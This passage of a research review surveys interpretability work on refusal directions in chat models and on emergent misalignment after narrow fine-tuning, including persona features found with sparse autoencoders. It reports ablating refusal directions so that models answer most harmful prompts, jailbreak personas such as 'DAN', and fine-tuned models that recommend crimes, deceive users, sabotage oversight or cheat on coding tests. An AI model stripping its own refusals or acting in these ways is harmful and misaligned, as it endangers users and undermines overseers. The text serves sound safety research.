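$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\},$$

which contains every mixture of the vectors with no negative weights. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal. The weakest directions in a cone work less well as its dimension grows, especially in smaller models. Since the vectors $b_i$ are at right angles, two directions in one model can have a cosine of exactly zero and still both control refusal.

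Two perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. Removing one leaves the projection onto the other unchanged at that point in the network, but later layers are nonlinear and may use the first direction to compute the second. Wollschläger and colleagues found such a case, in which ablating one of two perpendicular refusal directions made activations in later layers point less towards the other.

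They therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence. If $x^{(l)}$ is the activation at layer $l$ and $x^{(l)}_{-\mu}$ is the activation there when $\mu$ has been ablated throughout the network, two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are independent when

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, \lambda) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-\mu}, \lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(l)}, \mu) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-\lambda}, \mu)$$

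at every layer under study. They trained several directions to come close to this standard. Each one stopped refusals more often than a random vector did, though later directions in the series tended to be weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together stopped more refusals, and four together beat the usual difference in means. Combining several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain. This additive effect is the best evidence that the independent directions don't all measure one signal, but it comes from a single small model.

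Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal, which goes further than the evidence. Gradient descent will find any vector that produces the desired text, whether or not the model relies on it in ordinary use. They also acknowledge that they trained every direction towards the same target responses, which they had generated using the difference-in-means direction. They partly address the first problem by finding prompts that reduced activity along one of the independent directions, which shows that text can affect it. But they did not identify which attention heads or MLPs write to each direction.

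The cones also make models harder to compare. If one model has many directions that control refusal, the directions found to work in two models may differ, even if the models are built alike.

### Harmfulness apart from refusal

The standard contrast between harmful and harmless prompts can't separate harmfulness from refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by including harmful instructions that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

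Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect whether an instruction is harmful at the last token of the instruction, and whether the model will refuse at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens. A harmful instruction that the model goes on to answer therefore resembles other harmful instructions at the first position, but resembles instructions that the model answers at the second. Adding a harmfulness direction taken from the first position made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless instructions, just as adding the refusal direction did.

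To distinguish the two directions, the researchers followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless instruction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is ambiguous, because a push towards refusal might also favour "No". A reader of the researchers' post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, asked what would happen without the request for one of the two words. The researchers replied that the refusal direction then gives mixed results, and that the model may ignore the question and decline. The harmfulness result is more convincing, because a general push towards refusal wouldn't produce an affirmative answer.

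Two other measurements support the separation between harmfulness and refusal. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of only 0.16 between the two directions. In Gemma, Joad and colleagues isolated refusal by comparing harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused with harmless prompts that it answered. The resulting direction had a cosine of about 0.10 with the usual refusal direction, which suggests that much of the usual direction may reflect harm. However, the Gemma measurement comes from a template token near the end of the prompt, where the finding of Zhao and colleagues implies that refused prompts should resemble each other whether or not they are harmful. The different models or an unusual sample of wrongly refused prompts might explain the conflict, but it remains unresolved.

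Two directions can produce the same refusals from different stages of the computation. A researcher who counts only refusals therefore can't tell which stage a direction belongs to, or whether two models share a mechanism. One model's "refusal direction" might mostly represent harm while another's represents the decision to decline.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

The eleven prompt sets differ in wording as well as in the reason for refusing. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled for wording with 213 matched groups of four prompts. In each group, one prompt asks for something the model can't know, such as a fictional person's phone number, and another asks for something it shouldn't provide, such as a real private individual's number. The other two are answerable versions of these, with the topic and structure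 kept as close as possible.

Son and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, along with a copy of each that they had fine-tuned on both kinds of refusal. Subtracting the matched controls gives one direction for knowledge-based refusal and another for safety-based refusal. At the layer where the two directions are most similar, their cosine is between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. The common wording doesn't explain this, since it largely cancels in the subtraction. Choosing the best layer makes the directions look somewhat more similar, though. The researchers also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the line midway between the two, but this follows from the cosines by trigonometry, so it isn't further evidence.

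The overlap is asymmetric. A classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their controls was right 80 to 86% of the time on the knowledge prompts, roughly as often as on the safety prompts. But a classifier trained on the knowledge prompts was right only 58 to 63% of the time on the safety prompts, where guessing would score 50%. The knowledge classifier seems to rely partly on something specific to unanswerable questions. Cosine similarity can't be used to detect this asymmetry, because it is the same whichever of the two vectors comes first.

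The differences between kinds of refusal are clearest in the last layers. There, the shared direction raises the probability of words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two directions separates words about availability from words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues describe a two-step process in which the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. Their evidence for this order is suggestive at best. They measured the projections without adjusting for the size of the activations, which usually grows through the network, so a gap between the two kinds of refusal would tend to widen in late layers anyway. The classifiers also transfer unevenly from the early layers onward, so the grounds for refusing already make some difference there.

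In the three fine-tuned models, removing the ten attention heads that contributed most to the knowledge-specific part of the signal shrank that part much more than removing random heads did. This identifies some of the components that contribute to it, but doesn't show that the heads have corresponding functions across the three models.

### The same model in different languages

Translating prompts is another way to test whether a direction recurs within one model, because the request stays the same while nearly every token changes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts into thirteen languages besides English. Ablating a direction derived from English made models from several families answer far more harmful prompts in the other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, directions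 from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, and the models answered around 90% or more of the harmful prompts in every language where they had normally refused. The directions are also roughly parallel across languages. "Universal" here refers to languages within each model, and the study did not transfer any vector from one model to another.

Labunets proposes that a dominant refusal direction forms because refusals begin with the same few words. Wang and colleagues had to identify typical refusal openings separately for each language, yet the directions still transferred across languages. Shared openings in English training data may have helped create the direction, but it works without those particular words.

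Yoruba was the exception. Even without intervention, the three models answered 57 to 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, and adding a refusal direction only partly restored refusal. Wang and colleagues suggest that models refuse less reliably outside English because harmful and harmless prompts are weakly separated. Their measure of separation fits this explanation only loosely. In Llama, separation is higher for Yoruba than for German, although the model answers 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 4% in German.

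In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (October 2026), Ivanova repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages: Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that the model answered.

| Direction ablated | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
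| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The English and Belarusian directions transfer well. The Bashkir direction has almost no effect on English prompts, and ablating it makes the model refuse more often in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction reliably affects refusal in any of the four languages. That conclusion is too strong for Tajik, because ablating the Tajik direction nearly triples the share of harmful Belarusian prompts that the model answers.

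These failures probably come more from poor measurement of the directions than from how the model refuses. The model answers about nine in ten harmful prompts in Bashkir and Tajik, so the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts captures little refusal. Poor machine translation may weaken that contrast further, and Ivanova could check the Bashkir translations least thoroughly. The choice of layer also matters. The Bashkir direction is at right angles to the English one at layer 30, where the English direction comes from, but the two agree better around layers 35 to 40.

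Adding the English direction cut the share of harmful prompts that the model answered from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse in these languages through much the same readout as in English, but harmful Bashkir and Tajik prompts rarely activate it.

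## The common misalignment direction in separately fine-tuned models

With emergent misalignment, unlike refusal, researchers can fine-tune several copies of one chat model on different harmful datasets and check whether the copies become misaligned along the same direction. The copies share the same coordinates, so researchers can compare their directions by cosine similarity and test a vector from one copy directly in another.

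The insecure-code models of Betley and colleagues are awkward to use for studying a common misalignment direction. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that fine-tuning on insecure code can produce misaligned answers that are also incoherent, so later researchers wrote new datasets outside coding.

### Model organisms trained on bad advice

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) released three such datasets with *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations about extreme sports. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), GPT-4o wrote all three, and each example pairs an innocent request with a subtly harmful answer. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reprints some of the examples. In one, a user who has started exercising and taking supplements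 asks about giving blood and is told that this rules out donating for at least six months. In another, a parent who wants to save for a child's education is advised to buy cryptocurrency instead.

The medical set has 7,049 examples and a matched control set of good advice (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*). The other two sets have no such control. One of Turner and colleagues' recipes adds rank-32 adapters to every attention and MLP matrix. Syed notes that Turner's group also used rank-1 adapters and reproduced the effect in several model sizes and families. An answer counts as misaligned if a judge model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

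Other groups have since used the datasets and found varying rates of misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained adapters for Qwen2.5-3B on each set. On 168 prompts from outside the training topics, the medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B and tested it on the eight questions from Betley and colleagues. They measured rates of 21.7% for the medical data, 13.9% for the financial data and 6.4% for the sports data, compared with 0.1% for insecure code.

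Fine-tuning does not reliably produce this misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed each of Turner and colleagues' datasets half and half with ordinary chat data and trained six models from two families. Only one, a Qwen3-8B trained on financial advice, became significantly misaligned. Nadaf cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) in which only 2 of 12 open-weight models became misaligned consistently across training runs. Any claim about a common misalignment direction therefore applies only to the models that become misaligned.

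### From answers to a direction

For each of 50 prompts, Haseeb and Tahir take one misaligned and one aligned response and run both through the fine-tuned model. At a given layer, they average the activations over the tokens of each response, which keeps long answers from dominating the result. They then take the difference in means between the misaligned and aligned responses.

Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that the direction may still reflect style or subject matter. Their medical model also wrote all the response pairs, which the financial and sports models then processed. Using the same texts removes one source of variation, but it may also make the three directions look more alike than they would if each model wrote its own answers.

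### The convergence claim

The best-known result about separately fine-tuned models comes from *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025). Later papers report that its fine-tunes on different datasets gave very similar misalignment directions. Li and colleagues say the cosine similarities were mostly above 0.8, and Nadaf says they were above 0.8 in all but four layers.

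Nadaf also reports ablation experiments by Soligo and colleagues. They took the misalignment direction from layer 24 of a fine-tuned model that gave misaligned answers 17% of the time. Ablating this direction at every layer reduced the rate to 0.25%, while ablating it only at layer 24 reduced it to 4%. Ablating the same direction in two models trained on other data and with different adapters removed 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

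The later papers do not fully agree on how Soligo and colleagues built the direction. Li and colleagues and *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describe a contrast between responses within one fine-tuned model, while Nadaf describes a contrast between the fine-tuned model and the original. A contrast between models would also pick up every other change from training, such as a shift towards shorter answers.

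All the models in the comparison were low-rank fine-tunes of a single Qwen2.5 checkpoint, so the result doesn't show whether other model families share the direction. Nadaf adds that Soligo and colleagues allowed that misalignment might have a more complex representation with several dimensions, even though intervening on one direction suppressed so much of it.

Other groups have found similar agreement within Qwen2.5. Nadaf compared directions from the three published organisms in the 14-billion-parameter model and got a cosine of 0.90, compared with a measured chance level of 0.11. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on six datasets and computed a direction from harmful and harmless answers in each. The medical, financial and sports directions had cosines of 0.65 to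 0.81 with one another, and the medical direction had cosines of 0.70 to 0.72 with the directions from bad legal advice and bad security advice.

Weckauff and colleagues also trained a classifier on each model's activations to separate harmful answers from harmless ones. Every classifier did better than chance on every other model, including those involving insecure code. This is weaker evidence than the ablation results, in which removing the direction changed what the models wrote. The classifiers use activations from the answers themselves, so they could work by recognising harmful text, which the original Qwen model may represent in the same way without any harmful training.

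Models with similar directions can still behave very differently. The medical model, for example, has nearly the same harm direction as the legal and security models but describes itself in the opposite way. When Weckauff and colleagues asked the models which of two AI systems they resembled, the medical, financial and sports models chose the misaligned one in 96 to 100% of runs. The legal, security and insecure-code models always chose the aligned one, although they too gave many harmful answers.

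Drake and Eberstadt found much less agreement between directions after whitening, which rescales the activation space so that the dimensions with the most variation no longer dominate the cosine. The financial and sports directions had a raw cosine of 0.57 but a whitened cosine of 0.04. Across four datasets, whitened cosines ranged from 0.03 to 0.27, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for repeated training runs on the same insecure code. Much of the raw similarity may therefore come from the shape of the activation space. That wouldn't invalidate the cross-model ablations of Soligo and colleagues, but it makes a raw cosine of 0.8 weaker evidence of a common direction on its own.

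### Advice data and code data

Li and colleagues challenged the convergence claim in August 2026 by looking beyond the three advice datasets. They extracted directions from fine-tunes of Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B and compared them at every layer. Besides advice and insecure code, they used a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, in which the assistant says it likes things such as out-of-tune recorder solos.

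| Model | Training sets compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical, financial | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical, insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial, insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical, aesthetic | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical, medical rewritten as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen | Medical, aesthetic rewritten as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

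Li and colleagues made the rewritten sets by changing the format and keeping the content. For example, they turned a question about favourite music into a request for a function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of music. They also rewrote insecure code as coding advice. Models trained on the code versions were on average 52.5% less misaligned than models trained on the advice versions.

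The rewritten medical data is the most informative case because the format changes while the bad advice stays the same. If the direction depended only on the harmful content, the two medical fine-tunes should agree about as well as the medical and financial ones do. They agree at only 0.46, so format matters. It isn't the only factor, since 0.46 is still far above chance.

Noise is unlikely to account for the gap. A less misaligned model gives fewer misaligned answers to average over, which makes the estimate of its direction less precise. But Drake and Eberstadt estimated directions from as few as 38 misaligned answers, and directions from separate halves of the answers were almost identical. Differences between training runs are a more serious concern, because Li and colleagues don't report how well two runs on the same data agree.

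Some behavioural evidence also suggests that the type of task matters. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on misaligned answers for one task, such as tutoring, in one subject. The misalignment carried over well to the same task in other subjects, but much less well to other tasks. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers another explanation for the contrast between advice and code. Its advice datasets caused more misalignment than insecure code, which the researchers attribute to how they generated the advice, not to anything inherent in code. Li and colleagues' rewriting test holds the content fixed, so format is the more likely cause in their experiments, although rewriting also adds a step to the data generation.

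The training method may exaggerate the gap between code and advice. Li and colleagues updated all the weights in every model, whereas Soligo and colleagues used low-rank adapters. Drake and Eberstadt found that when Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was trained on insecure code, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned with adapters and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also moved the activations slightly away from the misalignment direction, while adapters moved them towards it. Their highest whitened cosine, 0.27, was between the medical advice direction and a code direction that came from an adapter.

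So the cosine of −0.04 in Olmo may partly reflect a code model that learned insecure coding without becoming misaligned in the way the medical model did. The code model was also trained less, with one pass through about 6,000 examples rather than the medical model's three passes through 5,000. But Li and colleagues' insecure-code models were far from harmless, as four of them, including Olmo, averaged 27.68 on a 100-point scale of evilness over 2,000 ordinary user prompts. Repeating the Olmo comparison with adapters would show how much the training method contributes.

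### Removing one model's direction from another

In Olmo at layer 32, Li and colleagues found that ablating the insecure-code model's direction in the medical model raised the rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 15.28%, even though the low cosines suggest that this direction should have little effect there. Ablating the medical model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%.

The 4.48% baseline is low for a model organism. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B, a smaller relative, gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after researchers fine-tuned it on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. The datasets and questions differ, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Because the baseline is low, the drop to 1.30% is only about three percentage points, even though it is a 71% relative reduction. The rise to 15.28% is nearly 11 percentage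 points, which is harder to dismiss.

Still, this result comes from one ablation in one model at one layer, and Li and colleagues report no confidence interval. They also report no test of the medical direction in the code model and no random control direction, so the increase may not be specific to the insecure-code direction.

Another problem is that ablation sets the projection to zero, which isn't necessarily neutral. Suppose aligned answers normally have a projection of −20 on the insecure-code direction and misaligned ones −10. Ablation would then push the model past the misaligned value, and misalignment would rise even though the direction correctly separates the two kinds of answer. Li and colleagues don't report the projections, so this is only a possibility. They could check it by setting the projection to its average on aligned answers instead.

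Drake and Eberstadt ran a similar test with a random control. Their medical version of Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 21.4% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction in the most responsive layers reduced this to 9.8%, while ablating a random direction left it near 22%. Ablating the code direction did not remove the medical model's misalignment in either study, but it made the misalignment worse only in the Olmo experiment.

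### Universal direction or shared direction

The results of Li and colleagues are strong evidence against convergence, if the term means that every emergently misaligned copy of a model has nearly the same misalignment direction, whatever the training data. One solid exception would disprove that claim, and insecure code looks like one in both studies. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* reaches a similar conclusion with other datasets. Steering with its extracted directions did cause misaligned answers, but the directions were specific to each domain, and the paper finds no single "evilness" vector.

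Li and colleagues' results support a narrower claim, that similar training data leads to similar directions. Their medical and financial directions agree at 0.77 in Olmo, a different model family from the one Soligo and colleagues studied, and with full fine-tuning instead of adapters. The agreement of 0.80 between medical advice and aesthetic preferences extends the claim further, because aesthetic preferences, such as a taste for bad recorder music, aren't harmful advice. But both datasets are conversational, so the agreement could come from a shared form of misalignment or from a shared way of answering in conversation.

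The narrower claim is about a common readout within one base model, so it gives no reason to expect the medical direction in Olmo to correspond to the one in Qwen. Li and colleagues did not compare the two.

### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, which is strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. To test this, they measured resemblance in the original model, before any harmful training. They averaged the activations of the training prompts to get a centre $\mu$, and defined the distance of a new prompt $p$ with activation $h(p)$ as

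$$d(p) = 1 - \cos\big(h(p), \mu\big).$$

The researchers collected 822 test prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They kept only prompts that could plausibly get an evil answer, which they checked by telling a small Qwen model to be evil. Each fine-tuned model then answered the prompts, and GPT-5.4 scored the answers for evilness. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, grouped them into bins of up to 20, and correlated distance with average evilness across the bins.

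Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the mean rank correlation was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers. In the original models, the correlation was only −0.07. The relationship therefore comes from the fine-tuning and isn't just a property of the prompts.

The figure of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Averaging over 20 prompts removes much of the variation between them. Li and colleagues also report the layer with the best correlation for each model, although many other layers show the effect. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts tend to lie closer to the training data, so distance may partly measure how much freedom a prompt leaves for a harmful answer. This doesn't explain the results for insecure code, where Li and colleagues found no such tendency.

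The judge is another source of uncertainty. On 200 answers, GPT-5.4's scores correlated at 0.60 with human scores, and it agreed about as well with two other AI judges. Random scoring errors normally weaken a correlation, so they can't easily explain the −0.73, but a systematic error could, for instance if the judge scored advice higher than other kinds of answer. The ablation results depend less on fine distinctions because they count only answers that cross a threshold, but Li and colleagues did not check the judge separately for that test.

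Li and colleagues also added random tokens to the eight standard questions, or paraphrased them, and found that these small changes could alter evilness a great deal. Distance barely predicted the changes in evilness, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.07. The misalignment direction did somewhat better, at −0.06 to 0.69. The best predictor, at 0.33 to 0.75, was a new direction that they fitted to the original model's activations to predict the evilness of the fine-tuned model's answers. Even on this account, a linear direction carries useful information, but a separate direction must be fitted for each combination of model and dataset.

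### Fine-tuned models and models told to be evil

If harmful training simply gave a model an evil character, the model should behave much like one instructed to be evil. Li and colleagues tested this in four models by comparing versions fine-tuned on insecure code with versions instructed to be evil. They also tried a third method, placing eight examples of evil answers before each prompt. They used all 2,000 candidate prompts from Chatbot Arena because the smaller set had been selected partly using the instruction to be evil.

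The fine-tuned models showed the usual pattern, with a mean correlation of −0.75 between distance and evilness. The mean correlation was −0.08 for models told to be evil and 0.43 for models given examples. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from adopting a general evil persona.

The correlations behind these averages differ widely between models. With the instruction to be evil, the correlation was 0.69 in Gemma but −0.66 in Olmo. Olmo's fine-tuned model had a correlation of −0.65, so this measure doesn't distinguish it from the prompted one. The comparison shows that prompting and fine-tuning can have different effects, but a persona could play a part in both. Fine-tuning might make a harmful character more likely to appear, especially on prompts that resemble the training data, while an explicit instruction brings it out on almost any prompt.

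### How fine-tuning shifts the activations

In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to train on harmful data without causing broad misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with many different learning-rate schedules, none of which made much difference. Models that fitted the training data better were generally more misaligned. On the larger test sets, no run beat a worse-fitting run by more than about five points out of 100 on alignment. These results fit well with the idea of distance, but the search covered only one model and one dataset, so a better solution may exist elsewhere.

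They then measured how fine-tuning changes a model's activations on prompts, before it writes an answer. Directions built from responses may reflect the harmful text itself, which this method avoids. For each prompt, they subtracted the activation before fine-tuning from the activation after it. They did this for training prompts and unrelated test prompts, in two set-ups with financial advice and one with insecure code.

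To compare the shifts, they found the main components of variation $v_1, \dots, v_k$ among the shifts on training prompts. They then used these components, together with the average training shift $\mu$, to reconstruct the shift $x$ on each test prompt:

$$\hat x = \mu + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \langle x - \mu, v_j\rangle\, v_j.$$

With 128 components, the cosine between the reconstructed and true shifts was about 0.7 to 0.9 at the last token of the prompt. For comparison, 128 random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space would capture about 0.16 of a random vector's length. The overlap is substantial, even if the true chance level is higher because activations are concentrated in fewer dimensions.

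Zhang and colleagues compared shifts on different prompts within one fine-tuned model, whereas the convergence claim concerns the directions that Soligo and colleagues compared across separate fine-tunes. Zhang and colleagues' reconstruction also kept improving as they added components, so one common direction would capture only part of the change.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the more a test prompt's activations resembled those of the training prompts, the more similarly they shifted. At layer 32, this resemblance explained 84% of the variation in how well they could reconstruct the shifts, compared with 3% when they measured resemblance along random directions. At the final layer, the resemblance explained only 26%. Like Li and colleagues, they could therefore partly predict the effect of harmful training from the original model's activations.

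The overlap and its link to resemblance may not be specific to misalignment. Zhang and colleagues did not run the activation comparison on a harmless fine-tune, and training on any narrow set of answers might shift activations on related prompts in similar directions. They also found that training on even the most upvoted chemistry answers from an online forum caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the most downvoted ones. Comparing the shifts from those two datasets would help separate the effect of harmful answers from that of narrow training.

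## Misaligned-persona features found with sparse autoencoders

The labelled features of a sparse autoencoder make it easier to investigate what a difference in means represents, which the difference itself doesn't show. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (released in 2025, presented at ICLR 2026), OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to study what changes inside GPT-4o when a narrow fine-tune makes it misaligned.

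### Wrong advice in eight domains

The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers. All the sets of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and the correct ones did not. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

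Emergent misalignment doesn't require fine-tuning to undo a model's refusal training. The researchers tested this with a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before any fine-tuning, this model scored 7% for misalignment, about half of it from answers that recommended suicide to users with ordinary problems. Fine-tuning on wrong advice made it about as broadly misaligned as the standard GPT-4o given the same training. This fits the finding of Betley and colleagues that refusal and misalignment are separate behaviours.

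Another possibility is that the wrong answers carry over traits of GPT-4o, which was instructed to write them. Reinforcement learning rules this out, because the model writes its own answers and receives only a score. The researchers trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded insecure code or wrong advice on health, law or cars. It became misaligned in many of these runs, and a helpful-only version became more misaligned than the standard one. Long training also made the answers less coherent, so the researchers reported results from the last checkpoint with fewer than 5% incoherent answers.

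In their written reasoning, the trained o3-mini models sometimes took on characters such as a "bad boy" or "DAN" (Do Anything Now, from a well-known jailbreak prompt). The researchers suggest that a score alone can easily specify broad misalignment because the model already represents it.

### From 2.1 million features to ten

The researchers trained their autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of the base GPT-4o model, before chat training. Its dictionary has 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active at each token. They used the same dictionary for all the fine-tuned models, so the method can detect existing features that became stronger but not new features that fine-tuning created.

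For each feature $i$, they averaged its activation $a_i$ over 44 test prompts and the answers to them, and measured the change due to fine-tuning:

$$\Delta_i = \bar a_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar a_i^{\,\text{before}}.$$

They narrowed the features down in three steps.

1. They ranked the features by $\Delta_i$, averaged over nine misaligned models (eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code), and kept the top 1,000.
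2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
3. For each of the 40, they found the highest strength that left at most 10% of answers incoherent, and kept the ten features that caused the most misalignment at that strength.

The strongest of the ten is feature 10, named for having the tenth-largest average increase in activation. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. It became more active in every misaligned model the researchers examined, and the size of the increase separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This test is only partly independent, because nine of the misaligned models were used to rank the features. However, the feature was also active in the models trained on subtly wrong advice, which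 were not used in the ranking.

The researchers call feature 10 the "toxic persona". In pre-training text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks, especially those that ask the model to play a character without rules. When one such jailbreak is paired with an ordinary prompt, the feature's peak activation is higher on the jailbreak 96% of the time. Steering GPT-4o with the feature makes it write like a comically evil villain. Because these different kinds of evidence agree, the name is more credible than a label based only on example texts.

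The other nine features complicate the idea of a single misalignment direction. Several concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice or sarcastic characters in fiction, and another concerns understatement. The features are more similar to one another than random features are, but they are not the same. Obviously wrong advice tends to activate two of the sarcasm features, subtly wrong advice tends to activate the understatement feature, and insecure code produces the most distinctive pattern of activation. Steering with the toxic persona feature makes GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but doesn't make it less accurate, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features causes factual errors.

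Training on bad car advice may strengthen the toxic persona feature because the feature helps the model predict that advice. To test this, the researchers steered GPT-4o with the feature, without any fine-tuning, and measured how well it predicted the answers in each dataset. Its predictions improved on every wrong-advice dataset and got worse on almost every correct one. Strengthening the feature is therefore one way for training to reduce the model's error, and it would also bring out the persona's other behaviours. This is good evidence for why training strengthens the feature, but it doesn't show which weights change or which components write the feature. The researchers say that understanding how features relate to behaviour may require studying circuits.

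### An early signal, and a quick reversal

The toxic persona feature can become more active before tests detect misalignment. The researchers varied the share of incorrect examples in training sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong or 75% of the code was insecure. In both cases, the feature was already clearly more active at 5%, when measured misalignment was still 0%. The feature was also more active in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on coding tests. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but showed more deception of users and sabotage of oversight in other tests.

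These results support using the toxic persona feature as a warning sign, though it would not catch every problem. Fine-tuning on human-written answers sometimes produced responses that the grader labeled misaligned, even though the feature's activation barely rose. Those responses appeared alongside incoherent ones, which suggests that they had a different cause.

Reversing the misalignment took very little training. Fine-tuning the insecure-code GPT-4o on secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1% in 35 steps of four examples. Correct health advice reduced it to 0.5% in the same number of steps. When a wider set of behaviours was tested, some had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The model realigned with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one realigned with secure code, and its toxic persona feature stayed above the original level. So good advice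 from another domain seems to suppress the broad effect without fully undoing the original training.

OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, describes features related to answering questions or giving advice that become less active during harmful training. Restoring them makes misaligned models behave better. OpenAI interprets these features as protective and the persona features as actively driving misalignment. On this interpretation, misalignment involves both stronger misaligned-persona features and weaker assistant features, and a single difference in means would mix the two.

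### Four open-weight models

OpenAI's results come from closed models. In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues applied a similar method to four open-weight models from three families, using published autoencoders (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They then compared it with a copy trained on good advice from the same domain, rather than with the original model, so features that merely reflect medicine or law should cancel out.

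Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment. Among those that did, features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in all four models, while features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity fell. Vetter and colleagues picked about 30 candidate features per model by reading their labels, then used each one to steer models trained on good advice.

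| Model | Features steered | Features that caused misalignment | Strongest feature | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful Jailbreak Persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Megalomaniacal Declarations | 35.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic Praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian Strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

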